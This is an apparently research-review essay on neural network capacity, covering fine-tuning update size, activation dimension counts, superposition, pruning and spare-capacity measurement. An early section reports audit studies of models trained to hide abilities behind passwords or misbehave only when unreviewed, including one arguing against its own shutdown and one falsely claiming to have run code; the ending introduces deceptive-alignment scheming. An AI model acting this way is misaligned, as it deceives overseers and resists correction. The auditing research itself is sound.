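A fine-tuned model's description length is at most that of the base model plus that of the update. If the update takes 208 bits, the base and fine-tuned models are almost equally complicated. However small the update is, the fine-tuned model can use any amount of the base model to perform a task. After the update, any of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 7.6 billion parameters (about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each) may help to solve a math problem.

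Kulkarni and colleagues used a search method to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K by about 27 points, from 41.5 percent, with only two trained parameters. With greedy decoding, the original model often got stuck repeating itself and never finished its answer, and they attribute part of the gain to stopping this repetition. An update of two numbers is too small to contain the rules of arithmetic, but it can be enough to correct a fault that kept the model from using them.

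Researchers can also build such cases on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tests methods of finding the hidden ability. A password of eight random lowercase letters has about 38 bits, however large the ability it unlocks. Measuring the size of the ability would require a different test, such as finding how many parameters a model needs to learn it from scratch.

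The number of parameters that training needs can still help reveal what a model already contains. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one left out warnings about obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the bad behavior no more often from these models than from control models without it.

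The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of its hidden behavior, but updated only 5 percent of its parameters. All five showed the behavior more strongly than their controls. When the researchers updated far fewer parameters, neither the model nor its control learned anything, and when they updated all of them, both learned the behavior easily. The method therefore works only when the share of updated parameters is in a middle range, which differed between behaviors.

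Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5 percent of an adapter's parameters brought out 64 percent as much of this behavior as training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model. Some behaviors may be easier to learn than others, so a comparison between models is more convincing than one between behaviors. An auditor also has to suspect a particular behavior before writing examples of it, although examples of related behavior were enough in another test on seven models.

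## How many dimensions do a transformer's hidden activations use?

In a transformer with a width of 4,096, the residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. These vectors are the model's hidden activations. Researchers have counted the directions in which they vary in several ways, and most of the counts are below 100. Like the rank of a fine-tuning update, the count depends on the method and gives little information about how much the vectors hold. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the other directions are free to carry new computation.

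### Counting directions by variance

To count directions, researchers run a model on many texts and collect one vector from each, which gives a cloud of points. They then find the perpendicular directions in which the cloud spreads out most, called its principal components, and the variance λ along each. The participation ratio turns these variances into a single number:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

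The entropy-based effective rank first converts each variance into a share of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, and then calculates

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both formulas give k. They disagree when the variances are uneven. Suppose the cloud varies in 100 directions, with a variance of 100 in one and 1 in each of the others. The variances add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so the participation ratio is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. The effective rank is about 20. A third common measure, the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, gives 81 for a 90 percent share.

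| Measure | One variance of 100, ninety-nine of 1 | One variance of 10,000, ninety-nine of 1 | Ninety-nine variances of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 1.02 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 20 | 1.1 | 99 |
| Directions for 90% of the variance | 81 | 1 | 90 |
| Directions with any variance | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Removing the one large direction raises the participation ratio from 3.9 to 99, although the other directions are unchanged. A network could produce the spectrum with the large direction from a hundred equal variances by multiplying one number in the vector by 10. If the next layer divided that number by 10, no information would be lost.

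### Very large activations

Some activations in real transformers are large enough to cause this problem, often those at the first position of a text. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the vector at the first position of Llama 3.1 8B reaches 310 times the usual length.

Effective depth measures variation across layers rather than width. It is close to 1 if the residual stream looks the same at every layer, and equals the number of layers if no two layers look alike. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its effective depth was about 1.5. Leaving out the first position lowered it to about 1.1. In Gemma-3-12b, scaling every token's vector to the same length moved the model from well above the reference value to well below it.

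A low effective depth can come from the way the architecture adds up the updates from its layers, so these values don't show that the models waste their layers. The vectors after layers 20 and 21 look alike partly because both contain everything that the first 20 layers added. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if the updates from different layers were unrelated, a network with L layers would have an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. The same caution applies to counts of width.

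### Counting dimensions by nearest neighbors

Dimension counts based on variance measure only straight directions. Points on a circle vary in two directions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, even if the cloud is curved.

One way to estimate the number of dimensions is to use the distances between neighboring points. The number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a surface and r^d in d dimensions. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes the two-nearest-neighbor method step by step. The method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio is greater than x with probability x^(−d), so the median ratio is 2 on a line,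 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios.

For language models, the estimates are far below the width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that peak at about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds values often between 5 and 38 in models with widths up to 4,096, regardless of the model's size. The estimate also changes with depth. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), it peaks in the middle layers of every model, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen have another peak near the end. Researchers often interpret the rise and fall as a model building abstract representations and then narrowing them down to a prediction.

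Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that estimates of a representation's intrinsic dimension don't track the true value. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz functions, which increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can't turn a line into a surface, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of image networks and in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

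Schulte and Rügamer also tested the estimators on data of known dimension and found that the estimates fell further below the true dimension as that dimension grew. One reason is that in many dimensions even the nearest neighbors are far apart. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbors takes about a million times as many points, and these studies typically use about 10,000 texts.

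The argument about layers applies less directly to language models. Researchers usually measure only the last token's vector, and attention adds information to it from earlier tokens. The vector therefore depends on more than the same token's vector at the previous layer, so its dimension could really rise. However, there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so a model can produce only finitely many vectors from them, and a finite set of points has a true dimension of zero. An estimate of, say, 20 describes how the sampled vectors are spaced.

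Even an exact value for the intrinsic dimension would not show which directions are unused. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can span all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream.

### How a small change at the input spreads

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, counted dimensions by sensitivity. Changing a layer's input vector by a small amount δ changes its output by about Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives a matrix that relates a small change at the input to the change in the final residual stream. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the network amplifies changes in different directions. Fernando and Guitchounts used the squares of these singular values in place of the variances in the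 effective-rank formula.

The effective rank was about 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 out of 2,560 in Gemma 4 E4B. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 with random weights to about 42 at the end of pre-training, so the low rank comes mainly from training rather than the architecture.

To find the cause of this bottleneck, they split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a part that feeds some directions into others. Removing the second part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models. In Llama, replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised it from about 7 to 216, so the bottleneck depends on a learned pattern in how the layers mix directions.

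The numbers are approximate. Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values of the multiplied matrices to make the calculation feasible. This limits the effective rank to at most 512, so the figure of 326 for the untrained model is probably too low. They also calculated each Jacobian for the last token as if no text came before it, which leaves out everything the model does by attending to earlier tokens.

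They interpret the effective rank as an upper limit on how many independent features a model can carry from input to output in one pass. The actual number can be higher, because the effective rank can leave out directions that the network transmits but amplifies less than others. If each of 32 layers multiplies one direction by 1.2 and leaves another unchanged, together they multiply the first by 1.2³², or about 340. The effective rank of these two directions is then almost exactly 1, although the second arrives at its original strength.

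A Jacobian also describes only how the output responds to small changes around one input. A function that rounds its input to the nearest whole number has a rate of change of zero almost everywhere, yet its output depends entirely on the input. A feature that switches on only for certain texts may likewise have no effect on the Jacobian for other texts. The effective rank measures how concentrated the model's local sensitivity is, and it may not reflect every feature stored in the weights.

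### A narrow region around the prediction

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used the row of the output matrix that scores the predicted token to divide up the residual stream in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters:

1. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies along the predicted token's row.
2. Find the few directions in which the rest varies most between prompts (the leading directions), and remove them.
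3. Find the few directions in which what is left varies most (the secondary directions), and remove them too.
4. Treat everything else as the remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions.

The table gives participation ratios for five of the instruction-tuned models. "Short answers" refers to prompts that require a single word or letter as the answer, and "open-ended" refers to prompts that begin a story.

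| Model | Width | Leading, short answers | Secondary, short answers | Remainder, short answers | Leading, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |

None of these counts grows with width, so the measured variation takes up a smaller share of the dimensions in a wider model. The choice of prompts matters much more than width. Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the leading directions had an average participation ratio of 4.0 on the short-answer prompts and 13.6 on the open-ended ones. Guda concludes that the dimension depends on how many things the prompts require the model to distinguish.

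The prompts may almost completely explain the low counts. The short-answer set has 224 prompts, so the activations can vary in at most 223 directions. The prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because they are 14 questions in 16 versions each, which differ in four features of the wording. If the effects of these four features simply added up, they would span four directions, while the averages for the 14 questions can span at most 13. The measured values of about 4 and 10.5 are close to these numbers. The open-ended set has only 96 prompts.

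A model must use many more directions to predict ordinary text, since Godey and colleagues found that an output layer needs a rank of about 1,000 to work well. A wider model might well use more dimensions than a narrow one over all the text it can handle, but a test on a few hundred prompts could not detect this.

### When the data determine the dimension

Artificial data allow a better test because researchers know what a model must track to predict the data. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on sequences produced by simulated agents that pass symbols around a ring. Each agent has a hidden state that affects what it does next. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each state the agents might be in. With three agents, this takes up to 728 numbers if the model tracks every combination of the agents' states, but only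 24 if it tracks each agent separately.

The transformers learned the separate version. With three to five agents, the number of principal components needed to explain 80 or 95 percent of the variance in their activations was within one of the number that separate tracking requires. Their loss was within about 0.005 nats of the lowest possible.

The researchers then trained models with residual streams of width 60, 120 and 240 on the same three-agent data. In every run, five principal components were enough to explain 80 percent of the variance. Changing the data did affect the number of components needed. In a related experiment, the researchers removed one agent's actions from the training sequences, which makes the other agent's actions harder to predict. The number of components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average.

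Much of the extra width is probably unneeded in this setting, since the models at the standard width of 120 already predict almost perfectly. Ehrlich and colleagues didn't try to train anything new into the extra width. A language model differs because its training text contains far more information than its weights can store.

### Small variance and large effects

The variance along a direction depends on how often the direction is active as well as how strongly. A computation that responds only to a rare signal might produce a feature with the value 10 on one token in a million and 0 on all others, which has a variance of about 0.0001. Compared with directions that have a variance of 1, this feature adds almost nothing to a participation ratio or an effective rank, although it may determine the model's output on the rare tokens where it is active.

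Common computation can have low variance too. Guda disturbed different parts of the residual stream and measured the effect on the output. In one test, about an eighth of the way through the layers, Guda shuffled the numbers in the remainder and flipped some of their signs, which kept its length but destroyed its direction. This changed the model's next-token prediction by 2.8 nats of KL divergence on average, compared with about 0.05 nats when Guda rotated only the leading directions. Halving the remainder's length without changing its direction also changed the prediction by about 0.05 nats.

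The scrambled models usually still wrote coherent text, but only 6 percent of their answers were the same as before. So the remainder as a whole is necessary, but the test doesn't show that every direction in it is necessary, because the effect comes from scrambling thousands of directions at once. An effect of 2.8 nats spread evenly over 4,000 directions is only 0.0007 nats per direction. The remainder also contains much of what the vectors for all prompts have in common. This shared part doesn't vary between prompts, but scrambling it could push the activations far outside their range in training.

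Guda's tests on smaller groups of directions are more informative. Guda rotated one group at a time within itself at every generated token, about 70 percent of the way through the layers.

| Directions rotated | Number of directions | Average tokens before the text changed | Answers that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 12 | 1.2 | 6.1% |
| Secondary | 16 | 5.6 | 4.0% |
| Highest-variance part of the remainder | 33–51 | 6.5 | 9.0% |

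Rotating 12 random directions usually left the answer essentially the same. Guda also looked for the directions in which the remainder changes most from one token to the next. Rotating 64 of them (10 in Mistral 7B) made 92 percent of answers break down, often into strings of unrelated words. These directions vary a great deal while the model is writing, but they are not among those that vary most between prompts, so a count based on variation between prompts gives them little weight.

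Low-variance directions aren't necessarily important either. Ehrlich and colleagues report that some low-variance directions in their models seemed to reflect the model's beliefs about an agent but had little effect on its predictions. Since rotating 12 random directions did little visible damage, many small groups of directions may be nearly dispensable. That test covered only answers of up to 64 tokens, so it could have missed small increases in loss and effects on rare inputs. To find out whether a direction is in use, researchers have to disturb it and measure the loss on a wide range of text.

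### Features that share directions

Even if researchers knew which directions were in use, they could not infer the number of features, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative results into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active with a value of 1, each reads 0.5 instead. If all three are active with equal values, their directions cancel out and every result is zero, just as it would be if none were active. Superposition therefore works best when few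 features are active at once. Because the plane has only two dimensions, counting dimensions by variance gives at most 2 for these three features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied how small trained networks assign dimensions to features. When features were often active, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. They represented more features than they had dimensions when features were rarely active.

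A wide residual stream can represent a very large number of features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, where 1 means they are identical. By a standard probability argument, about 28,000 directions can fit with no two overlapping by more than 0.1. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number to more than 10¹⁷.

Far fewer features can be active at once. If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, they add noise of about √(k/4,096) to each reading. With 40 active features the noise is about 0.1, which a threshold can easily remove. With 1,000 it is about 0.5, which makes it hard to tell an active feature from an inactive one.

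Computing with overlapping features is harder than representing them, because the weights have to specify what to compute. Suppose a layer computes many new features, each active only when a particular pair of the 28,000 existing ones is active. There are about 390 million pairs, so specifying one takes about 28.5 bits. If each of the layer's roughly 200 million weights can store 3.6 bits, as Morris and colleagues measured, the layer can compute at most about 25 million arbitrary features of this kind. That is far more than the layer's 4,096 dimensions, but far fewer than the number of directions available to represent features.

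Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a general version of this limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). For a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They constructed networks that come close to the limit, but training may not produce networks this efficient.

Subtracting the measured dimension of a model's activations from its width doesn't give its unused capacity. If the activations have a participation ratio of 40 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the remaining directions may still carry weak or rare signals that the model needs. A model that uses every direction may also have room for another feature, if that feature is rarely active and the weights can store how to compute it. Whenever the new feature is active, it adds some noise to the features that share its directions.

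## Does a compressible network have room to learn something new?

If researchers can delete 80 percent of a network's weights without raising its loss, then a smaller network can do the original task. This doesn't show that 80 percent of the network's capacity is free for something new, because nobody has tried to train anything into the deleted weights.

Those weights may already have been in use. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads that seemed redundant on a benchmark, including 471 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The pruned models did about as well on that benchmark, and sometimes better, but they reproduced far fewer memorized passages from their training data, and fewer still as the researchers removed more heads.

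Even if the loss stays the same on all the data that matter, the inference can fail in three ways. First, the extra weights may make the network tolerant of noise. Suppose five units compute the same 0-or-1 feature, each with an independent error of about 0.1, and the next layer checks whether their average is above 0.5. One unit would do almost as well, so the other four look redundant. But if a new task adds independent noise of about 0.2 to every unit, the average is still almost always right, while a single unit is wrong about 1.3 percent of the time.

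Second, training may need more weights to find a solution than the trained network needs to carry it out. Third, gradient descent may not be able to train the free weights. For example, if pruning sets all of a ReLU unit's weights and its bias to zero, the unit is dead, like those in Norton's Atari agents, and stays dead until someone reinitializes its weights.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether training needs the weights that pruning later removes. They used this procedure:

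1. Train a network from random starting weights.
2. Delete the weights closest to zero, usually about a fifth of those remaining.
3. Return the other weights to their starting values.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone from the same starting values to the same accuracy in no more steps. In a network with 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, the ticket with 21 percent of the weights learned fastest, reaching its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6 percent of the weights did about as well as the full network.

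The tickets depended on their starting values. When Frankle and Carbin gave them new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's when about 21 percent of the weights remained, instead of 2.9 percent. The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which suggests that their original values were not already close to the final ones. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible subnetworks, so training is more likely to find one that starts well. If so, most of the weights improve the odds of finding a solution and are not needed afterward.

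The original procedure failed on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested it on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). The pruned networks were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full ones, and hardly better than randomly chosen subnetworks. They matched the full networks only when the researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training, about 5.5 percent of the way through for ResNet-50 and 3.5 percent for Inception-v3. Later work extended this change to transformers, according to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025).

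The researchers trained two copies of each subnetwork from the same starting point, on the same data in different random orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. The subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if the networks along this line also worked well. Apparently the early steps of training have to determine which region of weight space the network will end up in before a small part of it can finish training on its own.

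The share of weights needed for training varies widely between networks. The table shows how many weights a subnetwork needed to match the full network on CIFAR-10 when it started from a suitable point early in training.

| Network | Parameters | Randomly chosen weights | Weights chosen by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | 80% | 13.4% |

Over 80 percent of VGG-16's weights are unnecessary even during training. ResNet-20 needs only 13.4 percent of its weights if they are chosen well, but 80 percent if they are chosen at random. Choosing well requires training the full network first, which is why *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) calls finding such weights in advance impractical.

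### Language models during and after training

Weights that a language model later loses can still lower its final loss. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, pruned models with 58 to 468 million parameters gradually during pre-training, removing 20 to 80 percent of the weights in their linear layers. The final loss followed the usual scaling law,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants, as long as N was the average number of parameters over the whole run. Suppose a model starts with 100 million parameters, ends with 20 million, and averages 60 million. By this law, it does about as well as a model that had 60 million throughout, and better than one that had 20 million throughout. The model with 60 million parameters is then compressible in principle, since 20 million can hold an equally good solution,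 but training it with only 20 million from the start would have given a worse result.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half and retrained it on another 50 billion. They tried eight pruning methods, and every pruned model did better than a model of the same size trained from scratch on the 50 billion tokens. When the model trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, only four of the eight pruned models predicted text better than it did. That advantage may partly come from extra computation, since the pruned models took about 1.6 times as much to produce because most of their training took place in the larger model.

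After pruning by about 81 percent and retraining on 50 billion tokens, the model was hardly better than one that started from random weights. So 80 percent of this language model could not be removed without loss, at least with the two methods tested at that level of pruning.

### Packing several tasks into one network

The direct test is to prune a network and train the freed weights on new tasks. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, did this with VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet, which have about 134 million parameters apart from the output layer. They set half or three quarters of the weights to zero, retrained the rest to recover accuracy, and froze them. Then they trained the zeroed weights to recognize bird species, with the frozen weights still contributing. The gradient could reach the zeroed weights because other weights kept the units active. They next zeroed three quarters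 of the new weights, retrained and froze the remainder, and did the same for car models and types of flowers.

The table gives the percentage of images each version got wrong. The packed results are averages over all six orders in which the new tasks can be added.

| Task | New output layer only | Packed, 50% of ImageNet weights freed | Packed, 75% freed | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
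| ImageNet | 28.4 | 29.3 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 56.4 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

All three tasks fit, though freeing more weights lowered ImageNet accuracy more. The method also worked on a much more compact network, DenseNet-121. Freeing half of its weights raised the ImageNet error by only 0.04 points, and results on the new tasks were within 2.4 points of those from separate networks.

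VGG-16 never ran out of free weights, but it did worse on tasks added later. With half of the ImageNet weights freed, the first new task had 67 million weights to train, the second 50 million and the third about 37 million. The error on the car classification task was 16.0 percent when it was added first, 18.3 percent when it was added second and 19.9 percent when it was added third.

A shortage of weights to hold the finished solution doesn't explain this. When cars came first, Mallya and Lazebnik deleted 90 percent of the new weights, which left fewer than 7 million, and the error was only 17.8 percent. When cars came third, more than five times that many weights were available to train, yet the error was higher. Either training needs many more weights than the finished solution, as in the lottery ticket experiments, or the frozen weights of the earlier tasks interfere.

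PackNet also runs only one task at a time. Someone has to tell the network which task an image belongs to, and a mask then switches off every weight added for later tasks. Learning a new task therefore can't make the network worse at old ones. The masks for four tasks take up 34 megabytes and store information that the weights alone don't.

To run several tasks at once, Mallya and Lazebnik had to free whole filters, the units of a convolutional network, so that the old filters could ignore the new ones. They could remove only 4,000 of 12,416 filters before ImageNet accuracy fell substantially, and 3,730 of those were in the last few layers, where they did little to help with new kinds of images. They could add only one task, and the network learned it poorly, with an error on cars of 34.8 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when they freed individual weights. A network may therefore have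 plenty of room for a task that it runs in place of the old one, but little for a task that it runs at the same time.

### Freeing directions instead of weights

Researchers can also free directions in a weight matrix. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (Zerihun, 2025) estimates how many directions a task needs. Zerihun took a vision transformer trained to sort small images into 100 classes, replaced its weight matrices with products of two thin matrices of rank r, which limited each product to r directions, and trained this smaller network to copy the original. Ranks between about 16 and 34 gave 85 to 95 percent of the original's accuracy. At rank 32, the smaller network had about an eleventh as many parameters as the original and classified 69.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 73.4 percent for the original.

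This is a single run on one dataset, and a drop of 4 percentage points is a generous tolerance. The estimate also depends on how well the small network is trained. The small network reached nearly 70 percent when trained to match the original's internal activations as well as its outputs, but only 57 to 61 percent with standard distillation, which matches only the output probabilities. A worse training method would therefore have given a higher estimate of the rank the task needs. Because the small network is new, the result doesn't show that the other directions in the original network were free.

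Some methods for language models try to train in those other directions. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) describes one called Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning. It protects the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and removes the part of each gradient that lies along them, so new training mostly uses the weaker ones. More important layers get more protected directions. The method resembles PackNet but needs no mask at test time. Without a mask, it can't guarantee that the old behavior survives, because a weak direction may still matter to the old task.

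*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) fine-tunes the model first and then undoes some of the weight changes, mainly those that are large relative to the original weight. The method assumes that the new task also has redundant parameters, so part of the update can be removed without much harm.

For some kinds of fine-tuning, it hardly matters which weights are trained. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random subset of a language model's parameters is enough for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, provided the subset is large enough. Because such training can work with very small updates, this result is weak evidence about how much new information the weights could hold.

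### Adding new parameters

Researchers can add new weights, which are certainly unused at first, instead of freeing old ones. Lok added 36 gated blocks to a transformer. The model's parameter Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each parameter, and its rank is the number of independent ways to change the model's output.

While the gates are at zero, they are the only new parameters that affect the output, so each block can raise the rank by at most one:

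rank after growth = rank before growth + 36

This holds exactly if the gates' effects are independent of one another and of any effect of changing the old parameters. Lok checked this against 64 random changes to the old parameters, and all 36 new ways remained. When a quarter of the new blocks could output only zeros, the count fell to the expected 27.

The count stayed at 36 even as the model got worse on text it had trained on earlier. When Lok froze the original parameters and trained only the new blocks on books, the loss on the original text rose from 4.7 to 6.5 bits per token. Training on code then did even more damage to what the model had learned from the books. The new directions the model used for code were almost perpendicular to those it had used for books, with a median angle of 86 degrees.

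A model with one weight shows how a network can lose what it has learned while its rank stays the same. If the output is wx, its rate of change with respect to w is x, whatever value w has. Setting w to a useless value ruins the output but leaves the rank at 1, because the rank measures how many ways the output can change, not how good it is.

Lok's count also measures only part of the new room. It includes the gates but not the millions of weights behind each one, so it can never exceed 36. In a second design, Lok left the gates at 1 and set the blocks' output weights to zero. The count started at 0 and rose to 36 with training. The blocks were usable even when the count was 0, because gradient descent could change their output weights from the first step.

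The model forgot even though its original weights were frozen and it had 604 million new ones to learn with. The new blocks also processed the original text, and nothing in the training penalized them for changing the model's predictions on it. An experiment to measure spare capacity therefore has to preserve the old behavior while training the model on something new.

### A protocol for measuring spare capacity

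A measurement could combine such a constraint with the random-token method of Morris and colleagues:

1. Measure the trained model's loss on a large and varied sample of ordinary text, and choose a tolerance ε.
2. Generate random token sequences with known information content, such as 704 bits each.
3. Train the model on these sequences, and add a penalty of strength μ for changing its predictions on ordinary text.
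4. Record how many bits about the sequences it has stored, and how much its loss on ordinary text has risen.
5. Repeat with other values of μ and with more sequences, until storing more bits always costs more loss.
6. Plot the most bits stored against the rise in loss. The spare capacity at tolerance ε is the height of the curve at ε.

An untrained copy of the model gives the total storage capacity. A model with 10 million parameters might store 36 million bits if it had no other task. If the trained model can store 25 million bits before its loss rises by 0.001 nats, about 70 percent of its capacity was spare at that tolerance. If the loss starts to rise with the first few thousand bits, hardly any was spare, however compressible the model is.

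Checking that the loss has changed by less than a small tolerance takes a lot of test text. If the change in loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, its average over a million independent tokens is uncertain by about 0.0001 nats. Another copy of the network should be trained on more ordinary text for the same number of steps. If its loss falls, some of the capacity that seemed spare could have been used for the original task.

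Like other measurements of storage capacity, the result would be a lower bound, and it would measure only storage. A model with room to store random sequences may still have trouble learning a new computation, which may need several layers to act in the right order.

### The closest published measurements

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured both how much a model learned, in facts rather than bits, and how much the training harmed it. They trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1 to 3,000 facts the model didn't know. The model learned 98 percent of the 3,000 facts, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell as the number of facts grew.

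The damage did not come from a lack of storage. Each adapter had about 1.8 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 3.5 million bits. Even at 50 bits per fact, 3,000 facts take only 150,000 bits. The damage also didn't grow steadily with the amount learned. The share of questions the model answered less reliably than before was 5.3 percent after it learned one fact, 24.5 percent after ten and 14.8 percent after fifty. The training included nothing to preserve the old answers, so the experiment is better evidence about careless fine-tuning than about spare capacity.

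*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* supplies the other half of the protocol. It counts bits exactly but doesn't hold the loss on ordinary text fixed. Stopping after 16,000 training steps instead of 256,000 lowered the bit counts by 14 to 34 percent. When the researchers gave adapters on pre-trained language models several times more data than the adapters could hold, training sometimes ended with nothing stored. Anyone following the protocol would therefore have to increase the number of sequences gradually and train for a long time at each size.

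The study that comes closest is *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pre-trained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. They minimized

loss on Spanish + μ · KL(original model‖new model)

and measured the KL divergence on text that the original model had generated. Varying μ gives a curve of Spanish loss against English loss, much like step 6 of the protocol.

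A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In further tests, strong penalties kept small or long-trained models from reaching a target Spanish loss within 100 passes through the data. The researchers also trained a small model on mixtures of the two languages until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both. The conflict therefore doesn't arise only because the model learns one language after the other.

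This is good evidence that a small model can run short of room, but it doesn't show how much room there was. Nobody knows how many bits of Spanish the models had to learn, or how much they could reuse from English. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had also not finished learning English, so more English text might have filled the room that Spanish took. A higher pre-training learning rate reduced forgetting even with the penalty, so part of the difference may come from how the models were trained rather than how full they were.

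Marek and colleagues did most of this work on models with at most 46 million parameters, and also used one with 205 million. In their one larger test, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the penalty, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. This shows that a billion-parameter model can learn a new skill with little visible harm to what it already knew, though the training may have done some harm, since those tests might not detect a small rise in loss. Replacing the Spanish text or the Verilog with random tokens would turn these experiments into the full protocol.

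## What would unneeded or hidden computation cost in loss?

A computation that the training task doesn't need can still raise the loss, because it takes up parameters and processing steps that could have been used for something useful. Scaling laws suggest that losing the parameters has a tiny effect. If 7 million of a language model's 70 billion parameters did nothing useful, its loss would rise by about 0.000003 nats per token. The final losses of small models that differ only in their random seeds vary by thousands of times that amount. Training might still remove the computation, because even a weak pressure against it can add up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

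Interest in this cost comes mainly from the debate about scheming.

### The resource argument

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares models that behave equally well in training for different reasons. One has the goals its developers intended. Another, a schemer, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. Developers can't tell the two apart by their behavior in training, so which one they get depends on what else the training process favors.

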